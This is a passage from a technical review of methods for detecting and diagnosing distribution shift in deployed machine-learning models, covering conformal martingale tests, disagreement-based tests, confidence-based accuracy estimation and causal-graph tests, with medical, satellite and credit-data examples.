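*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) also uses labels but tests for a different kind of change. It scores each new labelled example by how badly the model did, for example by the absolute difference between prediction and outcome. It then computes a conformal p-value, which is roughly the share of earlier scores that are at least as large. If nothing has changed, the p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.

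The test statistic is the wealth of an imaginary gambler who starts with 1 and bets that the p-values are not uniform. A single bet changes the wealth as follows:

Mₜ = Mₜ₋₁ × [1 + b(pₜ − 0.5)], with b = −1, 0 or 1

A gambler who bets on small p-values (b = −1) and sees a p-value of 0.1 multiplies their wealth by 1.4. The full method spreads the wealth over all three bets. While the p-values are uniform, the expected wealth never grows, and the probability that the wealth ever reaches c is at most 1/c. If the alarm is set to go off at a wealth of 100, the probability of a false alarm is therefore at most 1%.

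The standard form of this test can also raise an alarm for harmless shifts. WATCH avoids many of these alarms by applying covariate shift weights, q(x)/p(x), to the earlier scores. A domain classifier estimates the weights as data arrive. If p(y|x) is unchanged and the weights are right, the p-values stay uniform and the gambler cannot expect to win. An alarm therefore means that p(y|x) has changed or that the inputs have moved too far for the weights to correct.

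A second test of the same kind monitors only the inputs and starts the weighting when it detects a shift. Prinster and colleagues also use it for diagnosis. If only the main test raises an alarm, they diagnose a concept shift. If both do, they diagnose an extreme covariate shift. This rule doesn't account for compound shifts. If a hospital begins to receive older patients just as a new strain makes the disease more dangerous, both tests may raise alarms, and anyone following the rule would attribute the whole problem to the patients' ages.

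In an experiment on a US survey of medical spending, Prinster and colleagues changed the mix of people after the first 500 of 3,000 test cases. The model's prediction intervals still contained the true outcome at least 90% of the time, as intended, so the shift was harmless. The standard test raised an alarm anyway, but WATCH did not, and its intervals became narrower.

They also measured how many examples each method needed to detect harmful concept shifts, averaged over 200 runs. The first two columns show results with the probability of ever raising a false alarm set at 1%. The last two show results with one false alarm allowed per 20,000 examples on average.

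| Dataset | WATCH | Podkopaev and Ramdas | WATCH, restarting | Podkopaev and Ramdas, restarting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle rentals | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

WATCH raised an alarm three to five times as fast as Podkopaev and Ramdas's method under the stricter guarantee, but the two were much closer under the weaker one. The standard test without weights was as fast as WATCH throughout, so WATCH's speed does not come from its weights, which instead reduce unnecessary alarms. Podkopaev and Ramdas's method raises an alarm only when there is evidence that the average loss has risen, while WATCH responds to any change in the scores that the weights do not account for.

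### Disagreement between equally good models

The tests described so far need labels from deployment. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) introduces the Detectron, which tests for harm without them. It is based on the idea that the training data should determine the right answer wherever a model can be trusted. If another model fits the training data just as well but gives different answers on the new inputs, at least one of the two models is wrong there.

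The test tries to build such models. Starting from the deployed classifier f, it trains a new classifier g of the same kind to agree with the labels on the source data and to disagree with f on the unlabelled target inputs. For a target input, with N classes, the loss that encourages disagreement is

−[1/(N − 1)] Σ_{c ≠ f(x)} log g_c(x)

where g_c(x) is the probability that g gives to class c. This loss is small when g spreads its probability over the classes that f did not choose. Each target input has a weight of 1/(m + 1), where m is the number of target inputs. With 20 target inputs, disagreeing on all of them earns less than getting one more source example right, so g disagrees only where this costs it nothing on the source.

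The Detectron trains up to five such classifiers in turn, each on the inputs where the earlier ones still agree with f. Its test statistic is the share of target inputs on which at least one of them disagrees with f. To learn how much disagreement is normal, the researchers repeat the procedure 100 times on same-sized samples of source examples kept out of training. The Detectron raises an alarm if the target inputs produce more disagreement than 95% of those repetitions. A variant that uses the entropy of the classifiers' averaged predictions as its statistic was usually at least as powerful.

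Ginsberg and colleagues tested three natural shifts that had clearly reduced accuracy: re-collected CIFAR-10.1 images, Camelyon17 tissue slides from different hospitals, and heart disease records from different countries. The table gives power at a 5% false-alarm rate. "Best alternative" is the best of seven other methods at that sample size.

| Shift | New inputs | Detectron, entropy | Test on classifier outputs | Best alternative |
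|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 10 | 35% | 7% | 33% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 50 | 92% | 12% | 74% |
| Tissue slides | 10 | 97% | 16% | 42% |
| Tissue slides | 50 | 100% | 87% | 89% |
| Heart disease | 10 | 45% | 13% | 15% |
| Heart disease | 50 | 100% | 46% | 98% |

These results are impressive for so few inputs, but every shift in the table was harmful, so the experiments do not measure how often the test would flag harmless shifts. The method assumes covariate shift, since it treats the source labels as a guide to the correct labels on the target. It also depends on the type of model. A very flexible classifier may be able to disagree almost anywhere without losing accuracy on the source, and if training runs too long, disagreement approaches 100% even on unshifted data.

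### Estimating accuracy from confidence

A related approach estimates the accuracy itself. The simplest estimate is the model's average confidence, the average probability it gives to the class it predicts. If the model's probabilities are calibrated on the target and its average confidence is 80%, its accuracy is 80%. But neural networks calibrated on the source rarely stay calibrated after a shift, and they tend to be too confident.

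*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proposed average thresholded confidence. This method sets a confidence threshold so that the share of source examples below it equals the model's error rate on the source. The share of target inputs below the same threshold is the estimated error on the target. For example, if a model is wrong on 10% of source examples, and 10% of source examples have a confidence below 0.7, the threshold is 0.7. If 16% of target inputs fall below 0.7, the estimated target error is 16%. The method assumes that the threshold that matches the error rate on the source will also match it on the target.

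Garg and colleagues compared the estimates with the true accuracy on many shifted datasets. The table gives the average error, in percentage points, for models calibrated on source data.

| Target data | Thresholded confidence | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| New collections of ImageNet photographs | 0.8 | 6.0 |
| New CIFAR-10 photographs | 2.9 | 6.9 |
| Satellite images | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| Living things, new subtypes within each class | 11.4 | 26.1 |
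| Objects, new subtypes within each class | 18.3 | 29.9 |

The method works well for new photographs of familiar things. When it is applied to new subtypes, such as dog breeds missing from the training data, its estimates are too inaccurate to guide a decision about retraining.

Garg and colleagues also proved a limit on all such methods. Without assumptions about the classifier, labelled source data and unlabelled target data determine the target accuracy only if they determine q(y|x). A method that is right under covariate shift must therefore be wrong under some label shifts that produce the same inputs. The clinic shows how wrong. If the model gives flagged patients a 50% risk and others 1.2%, its average confidence after the flag rate rises to 34% is

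0.34 × 50% + 0.66 × 98.8% = 82%

This estimate is exactly right if referrals have changed and eight points too low if the disease has spread. If the scanner is at fault, the estimate is eight points too high, which is the dangerous error.

Drift alarms that check one feature at a time can miss harmful shifts. Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, added noise to a dataset on criminal reoffending. The change raised the model's false-positive rate, but a test on the age column did not detect it.

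### Hospitals where large shifts did and did not cause harm

Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, directly compared input shift with lost performance. They used PathGen-CLIP, a model trained on pairs of pathology images and text, without retraining it. The model classifies a patch of tissue as tumour or normal by which text description the patch matches more closely. The images came from five hospitals in the Camelyon17 collection. Three that shared a type of scanner served as the reference, and the other two, sites 4 and 5, each used a different scanner.

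Guan and Zhou drew 20 batches of 5,000 images, half of them showing tumours, from each of these two sites. They measured the shift relative to the ordinary variation between batches from the reference hospitals.

| | Site 4 | Site 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Shift by MMD | about 25 times normal | about 25 times normal |
| Shift by Mahalanobis distance | about 130 times normal | about 270 times normal |
| Change in AUC | −0.23 to −0.25 | +0.03 to +0.06 |
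| Change in confidence index | −0.05 to −0.06 | +0.09 to +0.12 |

The Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much each feature normally varies, was twice as large at the site where performance did not fall as at the site where it did. An alarm based on input shift would have flagged both sites, and using the size of the shift to judge which one was harmful would have identified the wrong site.

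The confidence index is twice the average distance of the predicted tumour probability from 0.5, so it is 0 when the model is undecided about every image and 1 when it is certain about all of them. It moved in the same direction as the AUC in every batch. But batches from one hospital share its scanner and staining, so the 40 batches are in effect only two cases, one harmful and one harmless. A model that became confidently wrong would have a high index, and the study did not test this case at either site. It also did not test changes in prevalence, because the numbers of tumour and normal images were equal.

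Whether a shift is harmful can depend on its direction. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (JAMA Network Open), Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) studied an early warning system that predicts deaths among hospital patients. According to Healthcare in Europe's *Responsible deployment of medical AI*, they examined shifts in diagnoses, demographics and hospital type, among others, at seven large hospitals in the Toronto area. They found harmful shifts when they applied models trained at community hospitals to academic hospitals, but models trained at academic hospitals transferred well to community ones. A symmetric measure such as the MMD has the same value in both directions, so it cannot capture this difference. Transfer learning and continual learning, which update a model with data from its new setting, helped limit the harm.

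### Population changes and broken pipelines

Some input shifts happen because the software that prepares the data has broken. Leest and colleagues give the example of a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. Recorded activity can fall because people are listening less, in which case more of them will leave. It can fall in the same way when a database join fails and the system records zero activity for people who still listen as much as ever, but their risk of leaving has not changed.

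They compared two ways to estimate performance without current labels. Importance weighting applies the covariate shift weights to old labelled users, which suits a change in the population. Optimal transport matches each current user to an old one and copies that user's label, assuming that the recorded features have changed but the outcomes have not. The table gives the average error over 30 simulations in the estimated F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1.

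| Cause of the shift | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| People listen less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Failed join | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked when its assumption held. When both causes were present, assuming no change worked better than using either method.

Leest and colleagues propose to reproduce each change separately on old labelled data. The analyst uses pipeline records, such as a flag for failed joins, to find which features broke and how often. The analyst then breaks the same features in the old data at the same rate, and reweights the old cases to match the current population on the features that still work. The model's performance on this altered data serves as the estimate of its current performance. With simulated missing data in the subscription dataset, the estimated accuracy was off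 by an average of 3.0 percentage points, compared with 4.9 for importance weighting and 13.5 for assuming no change. The researchers knew which faults they had introduced, which made the task easier than it would be in practice.

Leest and colleagues also followed the subscription model over 12 weeks, with five simulated faults and labels that arrived after 37 days. The tests helped show which faults to repair. In week 6 the join that supplies users' profiles failed for many users, but fixing it would have gained little. An error in how the system recorded payment types did more damage. In week 8 performance fell sharply, but the estimate did not show it. The fall also occurred without the simulated faults, and the share of users who left had nearly doubled in a week. They did not establish the cause. A change in p(y|x) could explain why the estimate did not show the fall, because their method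 assumes that the relationship between the reweighted features and the outcome has stayed the same.

### A concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged

One can easily construct a harmful shift that no label-free method can detect. Suppose the clinic's model uses a scan to predict whether a patient will fall ill within a month. Then a new strain of an infection arrives, mostly sparing the people who used to be vulnerable and affecting others. Patients' scans look the same as before, and the same kinds of patient come to the clinic.

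| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of scans | p(x) | p(x) |
| Patients flagged | 18% | 18% |
| Flagged patients who fall ill | 50% | 25% |
| Unflagged patients who fall ill | 1.2% | 10% |
| Accuracy | 90% | 78% |

A label-free method can use only the old labelled data, the model and the new scans. These have exactly the same distribution as they would if nothing had changed, so the method must behave the same way. A two-sample test with a 5% false-alarm rate still raises an alarm 5% of the time, whether it uses pixels, features or outputs. The Detectron finds no more disagreement than usual, and thresholded confidence still estimates accuracy at about 90%. Neither more scans nor a better representation of them would help.

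With labels, the clinic can test directly whether the error rate has risen. The rate is now 21.7%, and by the same rough calculation as before, the test by Podkopaev and Ramdas would need about 900 labelled cases to raise an alarm. If the clinic takes 20 scans a day and learns each outcome after a month, the alarm would take about 75 days.

An input alarm is a good reason to collect more labels quickly, but it should not be the only one. A clinic that checked outcomes only after an input alarm would probably never find this shift. Labelling only the most unusual scans, as Rabanser and colleagues suggested, would not help either. The clinic has to follow up a random sample of patients even when the inputs look stable.

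## Evidence from medicine and images that real shifts are mixed

Once the clinic's follow-up shows that its model has got worse, the staff have to decide how to correct it. The standard corrections for covariate shift and label shift are each designed for shifts that change only one thing, so whether either is a sensible default depends on how often real shifts do that.

### New times and places in WILDS

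In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled ten datasets with shifts that arise in practice, such as tissue slides from a new hospital. They treat each dataset as a mixture of domains, such as hospitals, regions or years. The target may contain domains absent from training, or the same domains in different proportions, and four of the ten datasets combine both changes. Either change can alter every factor of the joint distribution, as in Storkey's source component shift.

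One of the four contains satellite images, which a model sorts into 62 types of building or land use. The model trained on images taken before 2013. The table gives its accuracy on new locations from the same period and from 2016 onwards.

| Region | Before 2013 | 2016 onwards | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 69.1% | 32.3% | −36.8 |
| Asia | 58.9% | 55.4% | −3.5 |
| Europe | 58.4% | 55.6% | −2.8 |
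| Americas | 61.4% | 55.7% | −5.7 |
| Oceania | 69.9% | 59.1% | −10.8 |
| All images | 59.7% | 53.0% | −6.7 |

Before 2013, Africa was one of the model's best regions, despite having few training images. If the effects of time and region added up, the model's accuracy on Africa in the later period would have been about 62%. A developer who tested the model on each region before 2013, and then on the later period as a whole, would have missed the problem.

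When Koh and colleagues replaced half of the training data with images from 2013 to 2018, accuracy in the worst region rose from 32.3% to 48.6%, so the later images are not just harder to classify. They suggest that label shift may explain part of the drop, because the mix of building types in Africa differs greatly from the mix elsewhere. But they found no similarly large change in the mix over time, so label shift alone is unlikely to explain the drop.

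Combining shifts also hurt the performance of a model that estimated wealth from satellite images. The gap in its performance between urban and rural areas widened when it was applied to new countries. But on Amazon reviews, a model did about as well on its worst-served users whether or not it had seen those users in training.

WILDS shows that combined shifts can reduce performance much more than either shift alone. It cannot show how often they do, because Koh and colleagues chose datasets with large performance drops and left out several real shifts that did little harm. WILDS also describes shifts by where they came from, so it doesn't establish which conditional distributions changed.

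### Testing each arrow in a causal graph

Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, tested for each kind of change separately. They added an environment variable S, which is 0 for the source and 1 for the target, to a causal graph of the prediction task's variables. An arrow from S to a variable means the variable's distribution changes between environments even when its direct causes, or parents, are held fixed. A shift is compound if S has arrows to several variables.

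In the graph for skin conditions, age and sex (A) affect both the condition (Y) and the photographs (X), and the condition affects the photographs. An arrow from S to Y means the frequency of conditions differs between datasets among people of the same age and sex. An arrow from S to X means the photographs differ between datasets among people with the same condition, age and sex. Schrouff and colleagues call this second shift a covariate shift, but in the terms of the first section it is a class-conditional shift.

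To test for an arrow from S to a variable U with parents V, they balance the parents across the two environments:

1. Split the data from each environment into two parts.
2. On one part, train a classifier to predict the environment from V. Use its probabilities to estimate a weight for each example, proportional to 1/P(V | S = s).
3. On the other part, use a t-test to compare the weighted mean of U in the two environments.
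4. Repeat this on 100 random resamples and combine the results into one p-value.

Suppose that at each of two clinics, 5% of patients under 65 and 20% of older patients have a disease. Older patients make up 20% of patients at the first clinic and 60% at the second, so prevalence is 8% at the first and 14% at the second. If we weight the two age groups equally, prevalence is 12.5% at both clinics. Age accounts for the whole difference, so the graph needs no arrow from S to the disease.

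A difference in weighted means implies that the conditional distributions differ, but they can also differ when the weighted means are equal. If the second clinic's rates were 10% for younger patients and 15% for older ones, its weighted mean would still be 12.5%, and the test would miss a large change in who gets the disease.

For variables with many dimensions, such as images, Schrouff and colleagues followed Rabanser and colleagues in testing a trained model's outputs. When they compared random samples of the same data, the false-alarm rate ranged from 2% to 8.5%, against a target of 5%. When they removed cases so that the remaining acne patients were about ten years older, the tests correctly detected changes in age and in the labels, but none in the images.

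In another check, Schrouff and colleagues shuffled the condition labels at random. The tests detected a change in 19 of the 27 conditions and none in the images. The researchers considered the image result correct because they had not altered the images. But after shuffling, the images labelled as acne show many different conditions, so p(x|y) has changed, and the test appears to have missed this severe class-conditional shift.

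### Skin conditions in the United States, Colombia and Australia

The skin model was trained on 12,024 cases sent to a remote dermatology service in two US states. Schrouff and colleagues then applied it to 1,843 cases from a similar service in Colombia and 21,661 cases from skin cancer clinics in Australia and New Zealand. The table shows how often the correct condition was among the model's top three guesses.

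| Age | United States | Colombia | Australia and New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 88.5% | 81.9% | 87.5% |
| 30–44 | 88.4% | 80.2% | 77.6% |
| 45–64 | 88.9% | 74.7% | 68.4% |
| 65–89 | 87.8% | 69.0% | 66.2% |

The largest gap between age groups was 1.05 percentage points in the United States, 12.86 in Colombia, and about 21 in Australia and New Zealand.

The move to Colombia changed all three parts of the graph. The median age rose from 40 to 44, though the proportions of men and women were similar. Among people of the same age and sex, three of the 27 conditions had significantly different frequencies. Among those who also had the same condition, the images differed on one of the model's outputs. One visible difference was the number of photographs per case. Among older women with seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth, the median was three in the United States and five in Colombia.

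For Australia and New Zealand, the tests detected changes in 25 conditions and 21 outputs. A skin cancer clinic sees very different patients, but this sample was also nearly 12 times as large as the Colombian one, which gave the tests more power. The counts therefore do not measure how much more had changed. The tests also could not assess label quality. Biopsies confirmed some of the Australian labels, while the US labels came from clinicians' judgements.

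Schrouff and colleagues made the training data more varied by adding the Australian cases to the US ones, then tested the new model in Colombia. Overall performance fell less than before, but the gap in first-guess accuracy between age groups stayed at about 11 points. The combined training data still differed from the Colombian data in age, conditions and images.

### Intensive care records and undetected effects

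The second task was to use data from the first 24 hours of intensive care to predict whether a patient would stay more than three days. Schrouff and colleagues used records from one Boston hospital, with 17,641 patients from general units as the source and 10,442 from two heart units as the target.

Overall accuracy rose slightly, from 78.6% to 79.7%, so monitoring average error would not have raised an alarm. But the gap between men and women grew from about 1 percentage point to 2.7. The largest gap between age groups stayed at about 7 points, but patients aged 45 to 64, who were among the worse-served groups in the general units, were among the better-served in the heart units.

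| Variable | Held fixed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Age and sex | nothing | changed; 50% men in the source, 65% in the target |
| Earlier illnesses | age and sex | 5 of 30 changed |
| Treatments | age, sex and earlier illnesses | changed |
| Laboratory results and vital signs | all of the above | no change detected (p = 0.45) |
| Long stay | age, sex, earlier illnesses and treatments | no change detected (p = 0.18) |

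The last two tests may have had too little power to detect a change, so their results do not establish that laboratory results and length of stay kept the same relationship to the variables held fixed. In the test on length of stay, a classifier could use the variables held fixed to tell the two kinds of unit apart with 87% accuracy. Few patients in one kind of unit therefore had close counterparts in the other, and a few heavily weighted patients could dominate the comparison. In the test on earlier illnesses, the corresponding classifier was only 59% accurate, so the groups were much easier to balance.

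Schrouff and colleagues acknowledge that the test on length of stay may be underpowered, and say that their method can flag possible problems but not certify that a relationship is stable. A claim of stability would need a confidence interval narrow enough to exclude any change that matters. The tests also depend on the assumed graph, which here omits the reason for admission. That reason is probably a main cause of every variable in the graph, and it was not available to the model.

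Schrouff and colleagues then tried to make the model fairer using source data alone. They adjusted its predictions to satisfy equalized odds across age groups in the general units. This fairness criterion requires the model's average prediction to be the same in every group among patients with the same true outcome.

| | General units, before | General units, after | Heart units, before | Heart units, after |
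|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in equalized odds | 0.05 | 0.00001 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Largest accuracy gap between ages | 7 points | 0.8 points | 7 points | 11.4 points |

An adjustment that worked almost perfectly on the source gave worse results on the target than no adjustment. Equalized odds is guaranteed to carry over to the target if the model's inputs keep the same distribution among patients with the same age and outcome, but the tests had given good reason to doubt that this condition held. The result shows that success on the source is poor evidence of success after a compound shift, although one adjustment in one hospital cannot show that such adjustments usually do harm.

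### Shifts that researchers mix themselves

The medical shifts are naturally mixed. The researchers chose which clinics or units to compare, but not what would differ between them. Such data can show that several changes occur together, but the analyst has to infer what those changes are. An experimenter who builds the mixture knows its components and can measure what each one adds, but the result doesn't show how often that combination occurs naturally.

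Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, built mixtures of this kind from five image datasets with labelled attributes. They used one attribute as the label, such as the shape of an object, and three others, such as its colour, to create shifts:

- Spurious correlation: in training, nearly all squares are red and nearly all hearts are blue, but in the target colour and shape are unrelated.
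- Low data drift: some colours are rare in training but as common as the others in the target.
- Unseen data shift: some colours never appear in training.

Each dataset provided 33 cases with one, two or three of these shifts. Three naturally mixed datasets from WILDS brought the total to 168 source-target pairs. Jeon and colleagues tested 26 algorithms on these pairs, which required over 100,000 models.

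Combined shifts were harder on average than single ones. Spurious correlation was the hardest single shift. It was harder than the other two combined, and adding them to it made almost no further difference. Most of the damage from a mixture may therefore come from one component, which is a good reason to look for that component before trying to correct every shift.

These mixtures combine several changes to the inputs but, unlike a compound shift, leave the relationship between inputs and outcome unchanged. An object's shape is visible in the image whatever its colour, so p(y|x) stays the same in all of the cases built from drawn shapes, and none of them tests what happens when it changes too.

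Methods that helped with one shift tended to help with the others, including shifts they were not designed for. The table gives average accuracy for ResNet18, an ordinary image network, and for groups of methods, with and without pretraining on ImageNet.

| Method | Built shifts, no prior training | Built shifts, prior training | Natural shifts, no prior training | Natural shifts, prior training |
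|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet18 | 62.4% | 81.5% | 53.9% | 61.6% |
| Standard image augmentation | 69.8% | 83.7% | 51.2% | 68.3% |
| Methods for spurious correlation | 64.7% | 77.8% | 47.9% | 61.5% |
| Methods for rare groups | 61.6% | 78.5% | 44.3% | 63.3% |
| Methods for unseen domains | 63.2% | 80.7% | 53.4% | 67.8% |
| Methods for all three shifts | 60.5% | 81.0% | 47.6% | 63.9% |

Augmentation, which trains a model on randomly altered copies of its images, did best overall, but on the natural shifts it helped only pretrained models. Without pretraining, every group of methods did worse on average than the ordinary network. Koh and colleagues had similarly found that three robust training methods generally failed to beat ordinary training on WILDS, except on a dataset of online comments.

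Augmentation also raised accuracy when there was no shift, so its success across several shifts may reflect better models in general and does not imply that a practitioner can ignore the type of shift. None of the 26 algorithms used data from the target, unlike corrections such as importance weighting. The benchmark also used few attributes and made all their values equally frequent in the target, which is rare in real deployments.

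### Many small random changes

The causal graphs represent a shift as a few identifiable changes to an otherwise stable system. In *Out-of-distribution generalization under random, dense distributional shifts*, Jeong and Rothenhäusler (2024) call such shifts sparse. They propose that many real shifts are instead dense, meaning they are the sum of numerous small, unintended changes that affect every part of the distribution.

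To model this, they divide the possible examples into m regions with equal probability under one distribution, P. They then multiply each region's probability by a random positive weight W and rescale the results to sum to one, which gives a second distribution, Q. When m is large, the mean of any quantity φ changes by a random amount that is approximately normal:

E_Q[φ] − E_P[φ] ≈ Normal(0, δ² Var_P(φ)), with δ² = Var(W) / (m E[W]²)

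The same δ applies to every quantity, so inputs and outcomes move by similar amounts relative to their own spread. If δ is 0.05 at the original clinic, the flag rate of 18% would typically move by about 1.9 percentage points and the prevalence of 10% by about 1.5. The share of flagged patients who are ill would typically move by about 5.9 points, because averages over smaller groups move more. No factor of the joint distribution stays fixed, so neither covariate shift nor label shift would describe the change.

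Jeong and Rothenhäusler measured how the activity of 1,000 random pairs of genes varied together in each of 44 human tissues. For several tissues, the differences from brain cortex followed a normal distribution, as the model predicts. This supports the form of the model, but differences between tissues in the body are only loosely analogous to differences between the settings where predictors are deployed.

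Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, provide closer evidence from two projects in which laboratories repeated the same psychology experiments, covering 680 studies at 65 sites. They used the results at one site to predict those at another, with intervals meant to contain the second site's estimate 95% of the time. Intervals that assumed no shift contained it less often than that. Adjusting for participants' age, sex, education and other recorded traits did not fix this, and sometimes made it worse. Something other than the recorded traits must have differed between sites, even though the laboratories were trying to run the same experiments.

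They then measured each shift in units of its own standard deviation. On this scale, the change in outcomes given the recorded traits was usually smaller than the change in the traits themselves. This is consistent with the adjustment failing, because the traits explained little of the outcome. Suppose the part of an outcome that the traits predict has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the rest has a standard deviation of 1. A shift of 0.2 standard deviations in the first part changes the average outcome by 0.02, while a shift of 0.1 standard deviations in the second changes it by 0.1.

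If this pattern holds elsewhere, an analyst without target labels could use the shift in inputs to bound the concept shift. Intervals based on this idea had valid coverage in both projects and were much narrower than worst-case intervals. The pattern cannot hold everywhere, since a concept shift can leave the inputs unchanged. Jin and colleagues limit their claim to settings like these replications, and say the random model may not apply if, for example, one study recruits students and the next recruits only middle-aged people.

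*Distributionally robust and generalizable inference* (2022) states the crucial assumption that equally probable events undergo similar changes. This rules out changes that target one part of the data, such as a new scanner or a move from general intensive care to a heart unit, which selects patients for a particular kind of illness. Random changes better describe the remaining differences between two hospitals that use the same equipment and admit similar patients. Both kinds of change can occur together, and the tests by Schrouff and colleagues could easily miss the small ones.

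Analysts can check the random model by standardizing the changes in many features and comparing them with a normal distribution. A few extreme changes among many small ones would suggest a targeted shift. *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2025) extends the random model to changes that persist over time, but calls it a strong assumption. *Summary-powered prediction under distribution shift* (2026) uses the model to weigh data from several sources against summary statistics from the target.

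Wilkins-Reeves, Darmon and Sinha (2026), in *Estimate Level Adjustment For Inference With Proxies Under Random Distribution Shifts*, apply a related idea without modelling the individual data. They note that the assumptions of covariate and label shift are hard to validate, so some bias may remain after any correction. They treat this bias as a random draw for each site or period, and estimate its mean ρ and variance γ² from past cases where the truth eventually became known. If a new estimate has standard error σ, the adjusted 95% interval is

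estimate − ρ ± 1.96 √(σ² + γ²)

Suppose a hospital group has overestimated model error at past sites by one percentage point on average, and the discrepancies had a standard deviation of three points beyond sampling error. A new estimate of 12% with a standard error of one point then becomes 11% ± 6.2 points, instead of 12% ± 2. The wider interval better reflects the uncertainty from an unknown mixture of shifts, if the new site resembles the earlier ones. The model's error at a site with a kind of scanner that none of the others had could still fall well outside the interval.

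## Testing which part of the distribution changed

Schrouff and colleagues needed a causal graph to decide which changes to test for. An analyst with some labelled target data can also test directly for changes in p(x), p(y), p(x|y) and p(y|x), without a graph.

### Measuring drift in each factor

Webb, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Concept Drift*, measured each change by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It ranges from 0 to 1. For a conditional distribution they averaged the distance over the values of the other variable. For p(y|x) this gives

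Σ_x [(p(x) + q(x))/2] × ½ Σ_y |p(y|x) − q(y|x)|

With the flag as the only input, the clinic's value is 0.10 if the disease has spread, 0.06 if the scanner is at fault and 0 if referrals have changed.

In Australian electricity data, drift in the inputs rose sharply in May 1997, when trading between states began. Drift in p(x|y) rose almost identically, so the change was much the same in both classes. p(y) drifted little.

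The method requires discrete data, so Webb and colleagues cut every numerical feature into five bins. Ten features then give almost ten million cells, and two samples will rarely have points in the same cell. The measured distance is therefore close to 1 whether or not the distribution has changed. Webb and colleagues also gave no significance test, even though sampling noise alone makes the distance positive.

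### How DetectShift works

Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Framework for Dataset Shift Diagnostics*, replaced the bins with domain classifiers and added significance tests. Their method, DetectShift, has five steps:

1. Pool the labelled source and target examples, mark where each came from, and split the pool into a training part and a test part.
2. On the training part, train one domain classifier on x, one on y and one on both.
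3. Convert each classifier's probability c that an example is from the target into a density ratio, q/p = (n_P/n_Q) × c/(1 − c), where n_P and n_Q are the numbers of source and target training examples.
4. Average the logarithm of each ratio over the target examples in the test part. This estimates KL(X), KL(Y) and KL(X, Y).
5. Subtract to get the conditional divergences: KL(Y|X) = KL(X, Y) − KL(X), and KL(X|Y) = KL(X, Y) − KL(Y).

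The subtraction relies on the KL identity from the first section. When the labels are categories, DetectShift can use the class frequencies instead of a classifier on y.

To get a p-value, the analyst simulates data in which the null hypothesis holds and counts how often the simulated statistic is at least as large as the observed one. The simulation method depends on the hypothesis.

| Null hypothesis: no change in | Simulated data | Target labels needed |
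|---|---|---|
| p(x) | Shuffle the source and target marks across the whole test part | No |
| p(y) | The same | Yes |
| p(x, y) | The same | Yes |
| p(x\|y) | Shuffle the marks only among examples with the same label | Yes |
| p(y\|x) | Replace each target label with a random draw from a model of y given x | Yes |

Shuffling within a class is valid because, if p(x|y) has not changed, it makes no difference which dataset a member of the class came from. The equivalent for p(y|x) would be to shuffle among examples with the same x, but continuous inputs almost never repeat. DetectShift therefore draws new labels from a model fitted to the training part, so the test's reliability depends on how well that model estimates p(y|x).

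Maia Polo and colleagues proved that the false-alarm rate is at most α plus the expected total variation distance between the modelled and true joint distributions of the target test labels. This guarantee weakens as the test set grows. Suppose every label is a fair coin toss, but the modelled probability of heads is 52%. The distance is about 0.16 for 100 labels and 0.47 for 1,000, so at α = 5% the bound rises from 21% to 52%. The actual false-alarm rate may be much lower.

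*Measuring Differences between Conditional Distributions using Kernel Embeddings* (2026) keeps the labels and instead redraws the marks showing which dataset each example came from. The probability that an example is marked as source depends on its x. This requires a model of how the inputs of the two datasets differ, which may be easier to fit when there is plenty of unlabelled data.

### Credit records and handwritten digits

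In simulations, the DetectShift tests for p(x) and p(y) had about as much power as standard tests, and its tests for p(x|y) and p(y|x) had more power than the alternatives. But for that comparison, the researchers gave the p(y|x) test the true distribution of y given x, so the results don't show how often a poor model of that distribution would cause false alarms.

They then applied DetectShift to monthly Brazilian credit records from August 2019 to May 2020. The label was whether a person would fall 30 days behind on a debt within the next three months. They sampled 20,000 people a month and used five features, such as how punctually people paid their card bills.

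At first KL(X, Y), KL(X) and KL(X|Y) rose together. From February 2020, when the labels began to cover the months after COVID-19 reached Brazil, the gaps between KL(X, Y) and the other two widened. The gap from KL(X) is KL(Y|X) and the gap from KL(X|Y) is KL(Y), so a larger share of the shift came from changes in how often people fell behind on payments, both overall and at a given credit history. The researchers speculate that relief measures by banks, such as longer payment periods, were responsible. This is plausible, but the test cannot identify a cause.

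In the digits experiment, the source was MNIST and the target mixed MNIST with 0% to 50% USPS, another collection of handwritten digits. The tests soon detected changes in p(x) and p(x|y) but none in p(y) or p(y|x), which is the pattern of covariate shift. A logistic regression trained on MNIST images weighted by the density ratio from step 3 predicted the mixed digits better than an unweighted one.

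Here the diagnosis led to a useful correction, but the conditions were favourable. An image of a digit nearly determines its label, so it was reasonable to expect a stable p(y|x) before any test. With only about 310 test images in each dataset, the tests could have missed a modest change. Logistic regression on pixels is also misspecified, which is the case in which Shimodaira showed that weights help.

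In data from Brazilian school-leaving exams, DetectShift found that all the distributions it tests had changed from 2017 in each year from 2018 to 2020.

### Why every test of p(y|x) needs assumptions

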